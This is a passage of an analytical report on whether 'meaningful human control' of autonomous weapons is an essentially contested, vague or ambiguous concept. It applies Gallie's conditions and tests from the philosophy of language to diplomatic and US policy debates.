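Reasons still matter in this contest. A superb performance by the fast team may convert a wavering supporter of another team, who sees for the first time how much speed contributes to good bowling. It may make that team's loyal supporters slightly less confident without converting them. Gallie thought the waverer could convert rationally even though the same performance would not convince everybody.

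Waldron's 2002 article *Is the Rule of Law an Essentially Contested Concept (in Florida)?* explains that calling a concept "essentially" contested means that people disagree about its core and not just its borderlines. For instance, people disagree even about whether the United States is a good example of a democracy.

Gallie set out seven conditions for a concept of this kind:

1. It expresses approval of some achievement, as "the champions" does.
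2. The achievement has several parts, although people value it as a whole. Good bowling takes speed, direction and spin.
3. People can reasonably rank those parts in different orders of importance.
4. What counts as the achievement can change with circumstances, in ways that nobody can predict. A fast team may have to adapt its style to a slow alley.
5. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the concept, has some appreciation of their criteria, and uses the concept against them.
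6. The rival uses all derive from an original *exemplar* whose authority every side accepts, such as a famous earlier team that all the present teams try to imitate.
7. It is plausible that the competition between these uses sustains or develops the exemplar's achievement as well as possible.

Gallie admitted that a "radically confused" concept, one that only mixes up two different ideas, could meet the first five conditions. The exemplar and the benefits of competition are supposed to rule out such concepts. Without an exemplar, we could say that one team is trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight, so they have no reason to argue over who the champions are.

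### Testing the phrase

The term "meaningful human control" expresses approval. Enemark observed that no government in the debate had unambiguously advocated handing control entirely to machines. Control is more a safeguard than an achievement, but the term still meets the first condition well enough.

The phrase also meets the second condition. Enemark lists five signs that control is meaningful: it covers the critical functions of selecting and attacking targets, people can exercise it in time, they don't trust the AI too much, somebody can fairly take the blame, and the weapon's design supports it. Some of these signs can be present without the others. For example, an operator can have plenty of time but trust the machine's every suggestion.

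People rank the parts differently, as the third condition requires. The Harpy, an Israeli munition, searches for radars in much the same way as the desert munition described earlier. It can't fly beyond a set area or for longer than a set time. Enemark acknowledges these limits but doubts that the Harpy is under meaningful human control, because it may harm people who unexpectedly come close to the radar. Wood, who thinks that limits set beforehand can be enough, would give the Harpy's limits more weight.

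The fourth condition is easy to meet, since new weapons and defences keep changing how much control is possible. Gallie noted that such a concept is "persistently vague", because one proper use of it is no sure guide to the next. He also thought it was liable to be ambiguous at first, since people have different descriptions of the achievement in mind.

The fifth condition is only partly met. Campaigners and governments know that they disagree, and they criticise one another's accounts of control. But in Gallie's game every group of supporters wants its own team to be called the champions, whereas the United States prefers to speak of "appropriate" human judgement, and Russia opposed even the chair's replacement for "meaningful human control". One could reply that all these phrases express one concept, which the parties contest under several names. The article for the Center for Ethics and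 the Rule of Law argues that the American phrase and "meaningful human control" mean essentially the same thing once we look at what the law requires.

### Looking for an exemplar

Article 36's 2013 paper, the obvious origin of the phrase, isn't an exemplar in Gallie's sense. It was a campaigning organisation's proposal whose authority governments never accepted, and it described no achievement that people could imitate. Roff and Moyes later called meaningful human control "a space for discussion and negotiation", which fits an unfinished concept better than a model that everyone is trying to follow.

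But an exemplar can be much older than the phrase, and Gallie didn't require it to be precise. His exemplar for democracy was a long tradition of demands, revolts and reforms against inequality, from which many political movements claimed descent. For art, he conceded that there had been several independent traditions.

The best candidate for an exemplar of human control is the conscientious soldier. Williams finds that debates about whether autonomous weapons can obey the law rest on comparisons with such an ideal combatant. This soldier obeys the law, can answer for what happens, decides personally whether to kill and tries to spare civilians. The four purposes could then be four ways of ranking the same soldier's merits, just as the teams disagree about what made the exemplar's bowling good. Even Arkin's proposal fits, since it uses the ideal soldier as the standard that machines should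 meet or exceed.

This is an attractive account, but I doubt it goes far enough.

Until machines could select targets, people had no reason to treat human control of weapons as an achievement, because nearly every weapon had it. They admired soldiers for good conduct in war, which is a much wider concept.

Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, makes the exemplar central to Gallie's theory. Conservative and liberal Christians in the United States can't end their dispute by adopting separate names, because each group claims to be the true heir of a tradition that includes Jesus and the Bible. Evnine compares them to relatives fighting over "the family silver". The US government, by contrast, gave up little when it chose a different phrase for human control. Governments care a great deal about which weapons a treaty would forbid, but few seem to care who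 is the true heir of the conscientious soldier, so the sixth condition is met only loosely, if at all.

### Whose idea of a human?

Williams gives another reason to doubt that everyone accepts the same exemplar. Most of the debate is about "meaningful" and "control", but Williams thinks we first have to ask who counts as a "meaningful human". On this account, the debate assumes a particular Western idea of a person as a rational, rights-holding and implicitly male individual. The law that protects this individual has also historically excluded people whom Europeans considered uncivilised.

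In Daoist, Confucian and some Andean thought, a person's agency and moral worth exist in relationships with other people and, in some of these traditions, with the natural world. Someone who holds this view may not think control is secure once one officer has enough information and can take the blame. They might also ask whether the officer has any relationship with the people on the ground, and whether those people have any say in how the army uses the weapon.

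Williams found no sign of interest in what people who have lived under armed drones think about meaningful human control. This is a serious gap, because these people are among the most likely to encounter autonomous weapons. Researchers could ask them which tasks they would let such weapons perform, and how much military advantage they would give up for more control.

The broader claim is harder to assess. Many non-Western governments, including Brazil, Sri Lanka and South Africa, have based their positions on IHL. Williams replies that they are working within the same Western framework. That may be true, but if agreement with the framework only shows how dominant it is, it's hard to see what could count against the claim. Williams also leaves open what a relational account would require of a weapon, because answering that would take research with the communities concerned. For now, the argument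 shows that a definition could settle the meaning of "control" while still taking one side in the disagreement over "human".

### Whether the contest does any good

Waldron's example of a useful contest is the dispute over Florida's votes in the 2000 US presidential election. Katherine Harris, the state official who certified George W. Bush as the winner by 537 votes, called the rule of law the true victor. Her critics said she had undermined the rule of law, because she had also helped run Bush's campaign in the state. Some people thought the rule of law required going to court, while others thought it required an end to the litigation.

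Waldron points out that the two sides were continuing old arguments about whether law should limit officials' discretion or guide it, and whether judges protect the rule of law or threaten it. Aristotle had hesitated over similar questions. Waldron therefore takes "the rule of law" to mean more than "hooray for our side", though the political theorist Judith Shklar had already dismissed the phrase as "ruling-class chatter". He thinks each side understands the ideal better because it has to answer the other.

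People who value human decisions must answer Arkin's argument by saying what those decisions are worth if they lead to more deaths. If blame must be fair, simply naming a commander to take responsibility is not enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini combine several purposes in one proposal. It requires a high level of human control by default and allows exceptions for particular weapons only when states agree that less control would still fulfil all three human roles.

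The seventh condition is plausible for the scholarly debate but doubtful for the negotiations. Gallie warned that competition can also frustrate the activity that people value, or do too much harm. Philosophers can wait another century for a better account of democracy, but armies can buy more autonomous weapons while governments discuss them in Geneva, as they have since 2014. The US Supreme Court ended the Florida case within weeks without settling what the rule of law is, but no court can end the dispute in the CCW.

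### Contested, or essentially contested?

"Meaningful human control" therefore clearly meets four of Gallie's conditions, partly meets the fifth and may fail the two that are supposed to exclude confusion. Evnine notes that Gallie was inconsistent about whether those two help make a concept essentially contested or only justify continuing to use it. If they only justify continued use, the phrase might be essentially contested and still not worth keeping.

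People can also contest a concept without its being essentially contested. The encyclopedia article *Essentially contested concept* reports Clarke's distinction between calling a concept "contested", which means only that people disagree about it, and calling it "contestable", which attributes part of the disagreement to the concept itself. Governments might argue about human control simply because some want to sell autonomous weapons and others fear being attacked with them. Such interests surely explain part of the dispute, but not all of it, since scholars with no stake in weapons sales disagree along similar lines.

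In 1985 the philosopher Christine Swanton raised a different objection, that a concept can have a best account even if people have argued about it for a long time. We can look for the best account by testing each one against examples and principles that people already accept, and revising both until we see which account fits best. The case of the weapon that makes fewer mistakes is one such test. If almost everybody who thought about it carefully came to accept the weapon, that would count against the view that a person must decide on every attack.

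People may also be tempted to call a term essentially contested because doing so relieves them of the pressure to define it. Karklina (2022) makes this point about human dignity, another concept that critics consider incurably vague. An article for Just Security complains that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" may be only a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase", and a delegate could deflect that complaint by calling the term essentially contested.

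Waldron calls this use of the label a cop-out. Anyone who applies it has to show that the dispute over the concept improves people's understanding. Some statements about a contested concept are still plainly false, such as the statement that democracy is a living animal. No serious account of meaningful human control could count a weapon as under such control if it launched itself by accident while its crew was asleep.

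Ronald Dworkin's distinction between a concept and its conceptions may explain the dispute with fewer assumptions. Suppose a father tells his children to treat others fairly. He has some examples in mind, but he wants them to be fair even if some of those examples turn out to be wrong. He has given them the *concept* of fairness, and each child has to work out a *conception* of it. If he had told them to divide everything equally, he would have given them his own conception.

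The shared concept here might be that people must be involved in the use of force in whatever way makes their involvement worth having. The four purposes lead to rival conceptions of it. This account seems to fit better than Gallie's full theory. It needs no exemplar, so it doesn't matter that the phrase is recent, and it doesn't assume that competition is beneficial or that the dispute will last for ever. Its weakness is that the shared concept is so thin that two governments that both accept it may have agreed on almost nothing.

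### Arguing about a word on purpose

If the shared concept is so thin, the parties may mean different things by "meaningful human control". Their dispute might still be more than verbal, as Plunkett and Sundell (2013) explain in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*.

In an example from Plunkett and Sundell, Oscar and Callie are cooking chili for a party. They have both tasted it and agree about how hot it is, but Oscar calls it spicy and Callie says it isn't spicy at all. Each may be right by their own threshold for "spicy". They still disagree, because cooks stop adding spice once they agree that a dish is spicy, and Callie wants to add more. Plunkett and Sundell call this a *metalinguistic negotiation*, a dispute in which people argue about how they should use a word by using it in competing ways.

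Two delegates could have the same kind of argument about the weapon that nobody can override. One says it is under meaningful human control because the commander chose the roads and knew the error rate. The other says it isn't, because nobody chose the targets. They know the same facts and may mean different things by the phrase. But if a treaty allows only weapons under meaningful human control, whoever wins the argument also decides whether armies may use the weapon, so pointing out that the delegates use the phrase differently won't make either of them stop.

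Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, objects that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. The debate over human control gives this objection some support. A delegate who thinks that killing by algorithm violates human dignity would oppose the weapon even if the treaty never mentioned control. For this delegate, the argument about the phrase matters only because of a deeper disagreement about killing. The negotiation over the words explains why the delegates argue so persistently about a definition, but only their rival purposes explain why they want different definitions.

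### What a definition would settle

States could end the argument over usage by agreeing on a definition, and so could a court or legislature with authority over them, if one existed. But each of the obvious definitions favours one purpose. We can see this by applying them to the weapon that hits fewer civilian vehicles but can't be stopped.

| A weapon is under meaningful human control if | Purpose favoured | Result for this weapon |
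|---|---|---|
| a person decides on each target | Moral agency and dignity | Forbidden |
| somebody can fairly take the blame for each mistake | Accountability | Probably forbidden |
| its user can comply with IHL | Compliance with the law | Allowed on some roads |
| it harms fewer civilians than trained soldiers would | Better outcomes | Allowed, unless it leads to many more attacks |

Requiring all four purposes would be biased towards stricter control, because the weapon would fail if nobody decided on each target, however many civilians it saved. Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal has a milder version of this bias, since states would have to agree unanimously before anyone could use a weapon with less control. Requiring only one of the four would favour governments that want looser rules. Leaving a purpose out also favours one side, so the removal of ethical considerations from the 2026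 draft was a substantive change.

A definition that favors one view of what human control is for can still be useful. People obey many laws whose purpose they dispute, and an officer would at least know what the rule requires. Governments can also agree on a measure for different reasons. One might want operators to be able to cancel an attack because this prevents mistakes, and another because it keeps a person responsible for the killing.

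That agreement would last as long as both reasons supported the same measure. If tests showed that operators with a cancel button mostly stopped lawful attacks and hardly ever noticed civilians, the first government would want to remove the button and the second would want to keep it. They would then have to argue about what control is for, which they had avoided by agreeing on the text.

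## Tests for telling the diagnoses apart, applied to the critics

Two governments that disagree about whether a cancel button provides meaningful human control may disagree about what control is for. Or they may just be drawing a blurred line in different places, or using the same word in two senses. In each case, somebody is likely to complain that "meaningful human control" is too vague. We can tell the cases apart by working out what each would lead people to say next.

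### A score and a threshold

Let *x* stand for all the facts about a weapon and how people use it. Each sense of control gives those facts a score, *s*(*x*). If control means being able to stop an attack, the score could be the number of seconds the operator has to veto it. The weapon is under meaningful human control in that sense if *s*(*x*) ≥ *t*, where *t* is a threshold.

If everybody uses the same *s* and the same *t*, anyone who knows the facts can work out the answer. Each fault upsets a different part of the calculation:

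- Vagueness leaves *t* unsettled within a range.
- Ambiguity leaves several scoring functions in play, so that one speaker counts seconds while another scores the limits on the weapon's area and targets.
- Open texture leaves *s*(*x*) without a value for some new kind of *x*.
- Contestedness is a reasoned dispute over which *s* serves the right purpose.

Generality upsets nothing. A gun and a missile can both leave their operators 60 seconds, so one score covers two very different weapons.

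When nobody has settled how much a small search area counts against a short veto time, many scoring functions are possible, so the model can't distinguish this combinatory vagueness from ambiguity. To tell them apart, we have to ask the speakers. Someone who uses an ambiguous word means one of its senses, but someone who uses a word with unsettled weights has usually never chosen any weights.

### One gun, four disputes

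A hypothetical automatic gun protects warships in a harbour from fast attack boats, some of which have crews. The port closes the surrounding water to civilian boats at night. Radar alerts the operator when a boat comes within 1,500 metres of the ships, and the gun fires when the boat comes within 1,000 metres unless the operator vetoes the attack. If the boat is moving at 20 metres a second, the operator has 25 seconds to do so. All numbers about the gun are illustrative.

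The captain in charge of the harbour says the gun is under meaningful human control, but a visiting inspector says it isn't. At least four things could explain their disagreement.

The captain and the inspector may both be counting seconds. Suppose usage of "meaningful human control" rules out 15 seconds, allows 40 and leaves anything in between unsettled. If the captain sets the minimum at 20 and the inspector sets it at 30, they will disagree about a score of 25 even though neither has misused the term.

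Or the captain and the inspector may be judging different things. The captain is judging the limits on the gun, and requires that at least 95 of every 100 boats it would fire at without a veto be attackers. The captain knows the figure is 98. The inspector is counting seconds and wants 30, but there are only 25. Each is right in their own sense, and a short conversation would show them this.

Now suppose the navy gives the operator a program that can cancel attacks. The operator writes instructions about which boats to spare and goes to bed, and the program cancels the attack on any boat that fits the instructions. The operator still has 25 seconds for a veto if the program's vetoes count as the operator's, and none if they don't. There is a case for counting them, because a customer who has told the bank to refuse all payments above £500 may well say "I refused that payment". When people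 first counted veto time, whoever decided which boats to spare was also awake at the screen, so nobody had to settle whether a veto by instruction counts. The captain and the inspector could therefore agree on a threshold of 20 seconds and still not know whether to compare it with 25 seconds or zero.

Finally, they may understand each other and still disagree about which score a rule should use. In trials, operators given 25 seconds to veto an attack did so for only 4 of 10 stray fishing boats, while lit buoys around the closed water kept out 9 of 10. The captain wants control in order to protect fishermen, and so concludes that the rule should measure the limits. The inspector accepts both figures but thinks the rule is there to make sure a person decides whenever the gun might kill somebody, even an attacker, and measuring only the limits would not ensure that.

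### Five tests

Two of the tests below come from the philosophy of language. The combined procedure is new in this report, and nobody has tried it on real delegates.

The first test is whether the two sides still disagree once they agree on all the facts. If the inspector changes sides on learning that the operator really has 50 seconds, the disagreement was about the facts, not the wording.

Another test is to ban the word "control" and see what disagreement remains. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls this the method of elimination. Chalmers begins with William James's story of a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. People argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He passes from the north of it to the east, south and west, but he never gets behind it, because it always faces him. Once we have said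 that, nothing about the man or the squirrel remains in dispute. But people who disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer can give up the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether the defendant used the knife.

A treaty makes this test's results harder to interpret. Chalmers accepts that words matter when a court decides what counts as murder, and a treaty's wording could likewise decide whether the navy may switch on the gun. Even with the term banned, people will therefore almost always still disagree about whether the rules should allow the gun, so we have to look at the reasons they give. If the captain and the inspector can only say that 25 seconds seems like enough or not quite enough, the problem is probably vagueness. If the inspector says that a machine should not decide who dies, they disagree about purposes.

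The next test is to propose a precise line, such as a minimum of 30 seconds for a veto, and see what people object to. Someone troubled only by vagueness may want 20 seconds instead, but will still accept a line set in seconds. A captain who used the term to mean the limits on the gun will object to measuring control in seconds at all.

Another test is to give each side its own word, which Chalmers calls the "subscript gambit". Two people who disagree about what freedom is can talk about freedom₁ and freedom₂, each with a stated meaning, and see whether they still disagree. The captain could speak of "limit control" and the inspector of "veto control". If ambiguity was the only problem, they will agree that the gun has limit control and lacks veto control. If they disagree about purposes, they will want to know which one the treaty will require.

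The remaining test is to introduce a new kind of case, such as the digital deputy, and see whether people hesitate even though they know all the facts and have agreed on a threshold.

Agreeing on the facts only removes disputes that were never about wording. The other tests should give different results for each fault.

| Test | Vagueness | Ambiguity | Open texture | Contestedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
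| Ban the word "control" | People still differ over where to put the line | Nothing is left to dispute | People still don't know how to treat the new case | People still differ over what the rule is for |
| Offer a precise line | They object to its place | They object to the scale until they separate the senses | They accept it for familiar weapons only | They object to the scale and give reasons |
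| Offer each side its own word | Each word still has a blurred edge | The dispute ends | Each word may fail in the next new case | They argue over which word the rule should use |
| Introduce a new kind of case | They answer easily if the score is far from the line | Each side answers confidently in its own sense | They hesitate, or have to make a decision | Each side argues from its own purpose |

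### Where the tests fail

Real disputes are often what Chalmers calls "partly verbal", in that people mean different things by a word and also disagree about the things they mean. The captain, for example, may use "control" to mean limits and also believe that limits matter more than vetoes. The best response is to resolve the verbal part and then run the tests again on what remains.

Banning a word can also leave people unable to state a disagreement they still have, as would happen if they gave up "good" in a language with no other moral word. Chalmers calls this vocabulary exhaustion and thinks it is rare in English. But if the inspector cannot explain what it is for a person to *decide* on a killing without referring to control, that doesn't prove the dispute was only about a word.

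Insincere objections are a bigger problem. A delegate may call a term vague because their government wants no rule at all. Miller's account of verbal disputes in *Merely Verbal Disputes and Common Ground* (2023) is meant to cover people who play devil's advocate. It relies on the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's notion of common ground, which is roughly what speakers accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they believe it. This account suits diplomacy because delegates speak on instructions. The tests can classify a delegate's objection, but they can't reveal the motive behind it.

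One useful check is to ask the delegate in advance which wording they would accept. A delegate who wants clarity should be able to describe a clear text. If they reject each clearer draft for a new reason, they probably object to having the rule, which can be an honest position but is not a complaint about meaning.

When we have only a critic's article or speech and can't ask these questions, the best evidence is usually the remedy the critic proposes, since people tend to ask for what would satisfy them.

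### Complaints about missing detail

In a 2015 Just Security article, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who worked on autonomous weapons at CNAS, feared that "meaningful human control" could be a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase." They thought that leaving the phrase undefined could, at worst, lead to bad policy.

They then said that a definition should address three worries they had found in the arguments of the phrase's supporters: that nobody would be accountable for what a weapon did, that people would hand over moral responsibility for killing, and that weapons would get out of control on the battlefield. It should also fit the way armed forces already fight. A fighter pilot may have only seconds to decide whether to fire at an enemy aircraft that is too far away to see. The pilot relies entirely on sensors and computers for information, and a computer guides the missile. Horowitz and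 Scharre say this pilot has meaningful human control, and that a definition that ruled out many uncontroversial weapons would miss what is new about autonomy.

These critics ask for detail and supply some, namely the CNAS list of informed decisions, sufficient information, and proper testing and training. Much of their complaint is therefore that the term is too general, which more detail can fix. The pilot example also bears on *s*. If a few seconds are enough for the pilot, veto time alone can't be the right score, and the harbour gun's 25 seconds may be plenty.

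Their remaining questions are harder to resolve. "Sufficient" information needs a threshold. They also ask at what level the requirement should apply, which is a question about what "control" means. Their three worries can conflict, as when a weapon makes fewer mistakes than soldiers but leaves nobody to blame for the ones it makes. A definition that addressed all three would have to give one of them priority.

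### Complaints about who controls what

The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof made a different complaint in a 2018 article for the ICRC's blog. She wrote that the phrase had broad support but no agreed meaning. Her main example does not involve an autonomous weapon.

An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of the likely harm to civilians and a weapons recommendation. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and the commander have already approved the target. The pilot flies within range of the compound, and a computer suggests the best moment to release the bombs. The pilot presses a switch without having seen the target, and the bombs steer themselves by satellite. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the compound or assesses whether the attack is lawful.

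According to Ekelhof, one can argue either way about whether this pilot has meaningful human control. The pilot presses a switch when a computer suggests it, which looks like the empty button-pushing that Article 36 wanted to exclude. But the pilot also expects a particular effect on a known target. Both sides agree on what the pilot saw, knew and did, so if we ban the word "control", they have nothing left to dispute about the pilot.

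Ekelhof thinks we should instead ask how the whole military organisation controls its critical targeting decisions, because control is "distributed" among many people, most of whom do their work before anybody releases a weapon. So the complaint is mainly about words that speakers leave out. The pilot's control over the bomb and the organisation's control over the attack need separate scores, because one can be high while the other is low. Drafters could fix this by saying who must control what.

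Ekelhof put the point more strongly in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), writing that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". The F-16 case supports a weaker claim, that people know at least two things the phrase could mean in practice but have failed to say which one they intend. Distributed control would not settle how much control is enough, either. Ekelhof allowed that the original phrase might still help to set that threshold if applied to the organisation as a whole.

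### One complaint from three governments

At the GGE's online consultation on 28 May 2025, the United States, Russia and South Korea complained that governments could read the chair's expression, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", in different ways. That expression is the successor to "meaningful human control", and the US made the same criticism of both.

South Korea's complaint is the easiest to classify because it concerned ambiguity and missing detail, and South Korea proposed a remedy. Varella reports that South Korea agreed new rules were needed but wanted them clearly defined. It would have preferred to discuss practical measures, but if the expression stayed in the text, it wanted a footnote or a single page explaining it. Austria suggested an annex with examples of good practice, which would help with both the ambiguity and the missing detail but would not establish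 how much control is enough in cases that resemble none of the examples.

The US objected that states interpret human control and related terms differently, and that combining judgement and control "in a single package" leaves even more room for interpretation. It also said that IHL doesn't require human control, and that the group should instead spell out existing legal duties and measures for carrying them out.

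The point about the package is a good one, because a rule that requires both judgement and control needs a score for each and a provision on whether a lot of one can make up for a lack of the other. At the same meeting, South Africa and Australia did not even use "control" to mean the same thing.

But a definition would answer only this part of the American case. Even if states agreed on an exact meaning, the US could still say that IHL does not require that kind of control. Other governments' positions show that the two objections are separate. Australia agreed with the US that human control is not an independent legal requirement, but supported the expression as a compromise. South Korea wanted new rules even though it shared the American worry about clarity.

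Russia said that the expression had no general relation to international law and was too subjective. It also wanted states to keep discretion over the specific forms and methods of human control. A precise definition would reduce that discretion, so Russia is unlikely to want one. The two positions are consistent, because a government can reasonably fear that others will use a subjective term to condemn its weapons, and prefer to have no such term. In that case, it objects to being bound by a shared standard, and better drafting won't remove the objection.

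### Replies to the three governments

Article 36 replied that both expressions were an "overarching shorthand" for the human element that the use of these weapons requires, and that more specific rules about the context and understanding the weapon would give the shorthand its substance. It said the chair's text already took this approach, since it did not impose the expression as a blanket obligation. The US answered that a shorthand would only confuse matters.

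Article 36's reply answers a complaint about generality. A heading can be as general as "road safety" without doing harm if the rules under it specify what drivers must do. The reply also answers the American complaint if a state complies by following the listed rules, since it then doesn't matter much that the heading is unclear. But if a state can follow every listed rule and still break the treaty by failing to ensure "human judgement and control", the unclear words are themselves a rule. The Americans had some reason to worry about this, because the chair's later draft of December 2025 called its list of measures incomplete.

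Brazil called the expression an elegant way to recognise that the control required depends on the weapon, its surroundings and its mission. It accepted that delegations understood human control differently, but said it was their job to bring clarity. It added that the expression was not an end in itself and that delegations still had to make it operational.

In the model, Brazil's claim is that *t* depends on the context. That explains why no single number appears in the text, but it doesn't make the threshold clearer within a given context, such as a harbour at night. Brazil is right that differing interpretations are a reason to keep drafting. They would be a reason to drop the term only if the differences could not be resolved, which nobody had shown.

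### Would a different adjective help?

Some critics would rather replace "meaningful" than define it. *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons* (Holland Michel 2026, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*) argues for "mindful human control" instead. It says that "meaningful" is too vague to be of practical use, because some people take meaningful control to require a hand on the trigger, while others would spread it across everyone who develops and deploys the weapon, including an engineer who writes targeting code. Although the article calls the term vague, this is a complaint about ambiguity, and it concerns the noun "control" more than the adjective, since a mindful engineer and a mindful operator would still be doing different things.

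Holland Michel's other complaint, about the purpose of control, is that measures such as a kill switch and a responsible chain of command give people the means of control without obliging them to exercise it. A mindful user is present, conscious and undistracted, and considers whether bias or tiredness might be affecting the decision. The weapon's interface could help, for example by making the user check other sources for nearby civilians before approving an attack. After an incident, investigators could ask whether the user was attentive and whether they trusted the machine uncritically.

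This does propose a new *s*, because it assesses the user's state of mind instead of the switches and procedures around the user. It would identify an operator who has a veto button but never thinks about pressing it. Holland Michel's claim that mindfulness is more precise and measurable is only partly true. Researchers can test whether operators notice things, but attention comes in degrees too, and someone still has to decide how much distraction is acceptable.

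The article also says a mindful act cannot be rushed. Horowitz and Scharre's fighter pilot is a difficulty for this view, because a pilot with five seconds to decide may be completely attentive and also in a great hurry. If the pilot counts as mindful, the standard doesn't slow decisions down. If not, it rules out a kind of combat that few people in the debate want to ban. An operator can also think carefully about false information.

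Holland Michel concedes that it may be too late to change the diplomats' vocabulary, and suggests using mindfulness as a test of whether control is meaningful. This seems a better use of the idea than changing the vocabulary, because it would keep the existing term and add a requirement about the user's attention, which drafters could discuss on its merits.

### Do the two camps mean the same thing?

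If "meaningful human control" and the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" have the same content, the dispute between their supporters is merely verbal. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, Roff recalls telling diplomats in a 2016 paper that the two camps were "essentially saying the same thing".

Both camps agree that legal duties fall on people, not weapons. Roff adds that American doctrine already distinguishes "positive control", which ensures that forces carry out authorised instructions, from "negative control", which prevents unauthorised use. Both kinds of control depend on rules, training and a chain of command. Roff insists that meaningful human control was always about such processes and never required anyone to physically control a weapon.

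Roff makes a good case that the two phrases can have the same content. Ekelhof also found many parallels between the detailed accounts of the rival concepts, and thought that most disputes were about marginal points. But Roff acknowledges that some participants reject non-physical control altogether, and those participants clearly mean something else.

The test of giving each side its own word also suggests that the dispute isn't merely verbal, because the US has had its own phrase since 2012 and the argument has continued. One explanation is that the parties largely agree about good military practice but disagree about whether a treaty should require it. Roff's argument can't settle that disagreement, because two governments can mean the same thing by a standard even if only one wants to be bound by it.

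### Testing "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The American phrase comes from a Pentagon policy directive. The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), says that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons will be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither this version nor the 2012 one made clear what level is appropriate or who decides, which is much the same complaint that the US makes about human control.

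American officials say the openness is intentional. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026) notes that the phrase has no agreed definition and that the United States said in 2016 that the right level of judgement changes with the circumstances. *Human Responsibility Retained* (Lieber Institute, 2026) adds that the right level can differ between functions of a single weapon. An anti-drone system under heavy attack may need less human input at the time than a loitering munition in a city.

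This repeats Brazil's defence of "context-appropriate". It may well be correct, but it ranks two thresholds without locating either. The Lieber Institute's article also describes operators in Gaza who spent about twenty seconds on each target that Israel's Lavender system recommended. The American directive doesn't bind Israel, but we can still ask whether twenty seconds allows an appropriate level of judgement. The phrase alone doesn't settle that question, so it is vague as well as dependent on context.

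The standard also seems to be ambiguous. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop" when using autonomous capabilities. The Lieber Institute's article takes the standard to mean that people must be able to intervene and override the weapon when necessary. Just Security's article says that operators need not be in constant control, provided they follow the law, safety rules and doctrine. The desert munition, which nobody could reach after launch, would fail the standard on the first two readings and might meet it on the third. The official's reading is especially hard to reconcile with the directive, which covers autonomous weapons as well as semi-autonomous ones.

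Even the verb can change what the phrase requires. The directive calls for a design that *allows* judgement, so a harbour gun with a good veto button might satisfy it even if nobody is watching the screen. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise" appropriate levels of judgement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The unattended gun would fail that requirement. NOTUS notes that the bill doesn't explain what the judgement would look like.

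New kinds of case also make it hard to tell what human judgement must cover. In a hypothetical case from Just Security's article, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation it spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. Someone exercised judgement about the formation, but it is unclear whether that judgement still covers each tank the drones now pursue separately. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system. If so, a directive about judgement in the use of weapons would have to apply to the software that produces the evidence for that judgement.

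People also seem to disagree about what the judgement is for. In Geneva, the US connects it with applying the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who is behind some of the Senate bill's provisions, told NOTUS that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". A machine that applied the law perfectly might serve the first purpose but would not serve the second.

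The American phrase therefore has every fault that the US finds in "meaningful human control", and probably some that it doesn't mention. The US position isn't hypocritical, though, because an unclear standard may cause more trouble among parties to a treaty than within one army. The Pentagon can tell its own officers what the directive means and discipline those who disagree. It also supplements the phrase with detailed requirements for testing, training and legal review. Parties to a treaty have no common superior to settle what an unclear standard means.

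The US objects to any fixed threshold, even a precise one, whereas a critic worried about vagueness would argue about where to put the line. Part of the US's reason is that circumstances vary, and separate lines for harbours, cities and open sea might partly meet that objection. But the Lieber Institute's article reports that the US also argues that fixed standards would weaken its forces against enemies who face no such constraints. That would be a reason to reject a binding line however clearly states drew it. In March 2026 the US proposed replacing "human control" with "good faith human judgement and care". This phrase is no more precise, and an honest operator with no chance to stop an attack might satisfy it.

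### The overdue revision

The US has had a chance to clarify its own phrase. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. As of 5 December, the 2023 wording was still the latest publicly available.

Horowitz complained in 2015 that meaningful human control lacked a definition, and was later responsible for updating the directive as a Pentagon official. The 2023 version kept the phrase "appropriate levels" without defining it. He told NOTUS that the Pentagon had drafted it so that it could adapt to new technologies. This is a fair reason to leave a policy open, and supporters of meaningful human control could give the same one.

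The June memorandum is more exact about some related words. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed", and "steerability" as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. The White House has given two senses of control separate names, which is the usual way to resolve ambiguity, although American diplomats resist the word "control" in Geneva. The definitions apply to AI in national security generally and set no minimum level of control for weapons. The phrase "as needed" also doesn't specify how quickly someone must be able to act.

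Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing to use many more autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new command for unmanned forces is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Unless the revised directive arrives first, the command's officers will have to decide for themselves how much judgement is appropriate, using the 2023 wording and any guidance from their superiors.

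## What happened when states tried to specify the term

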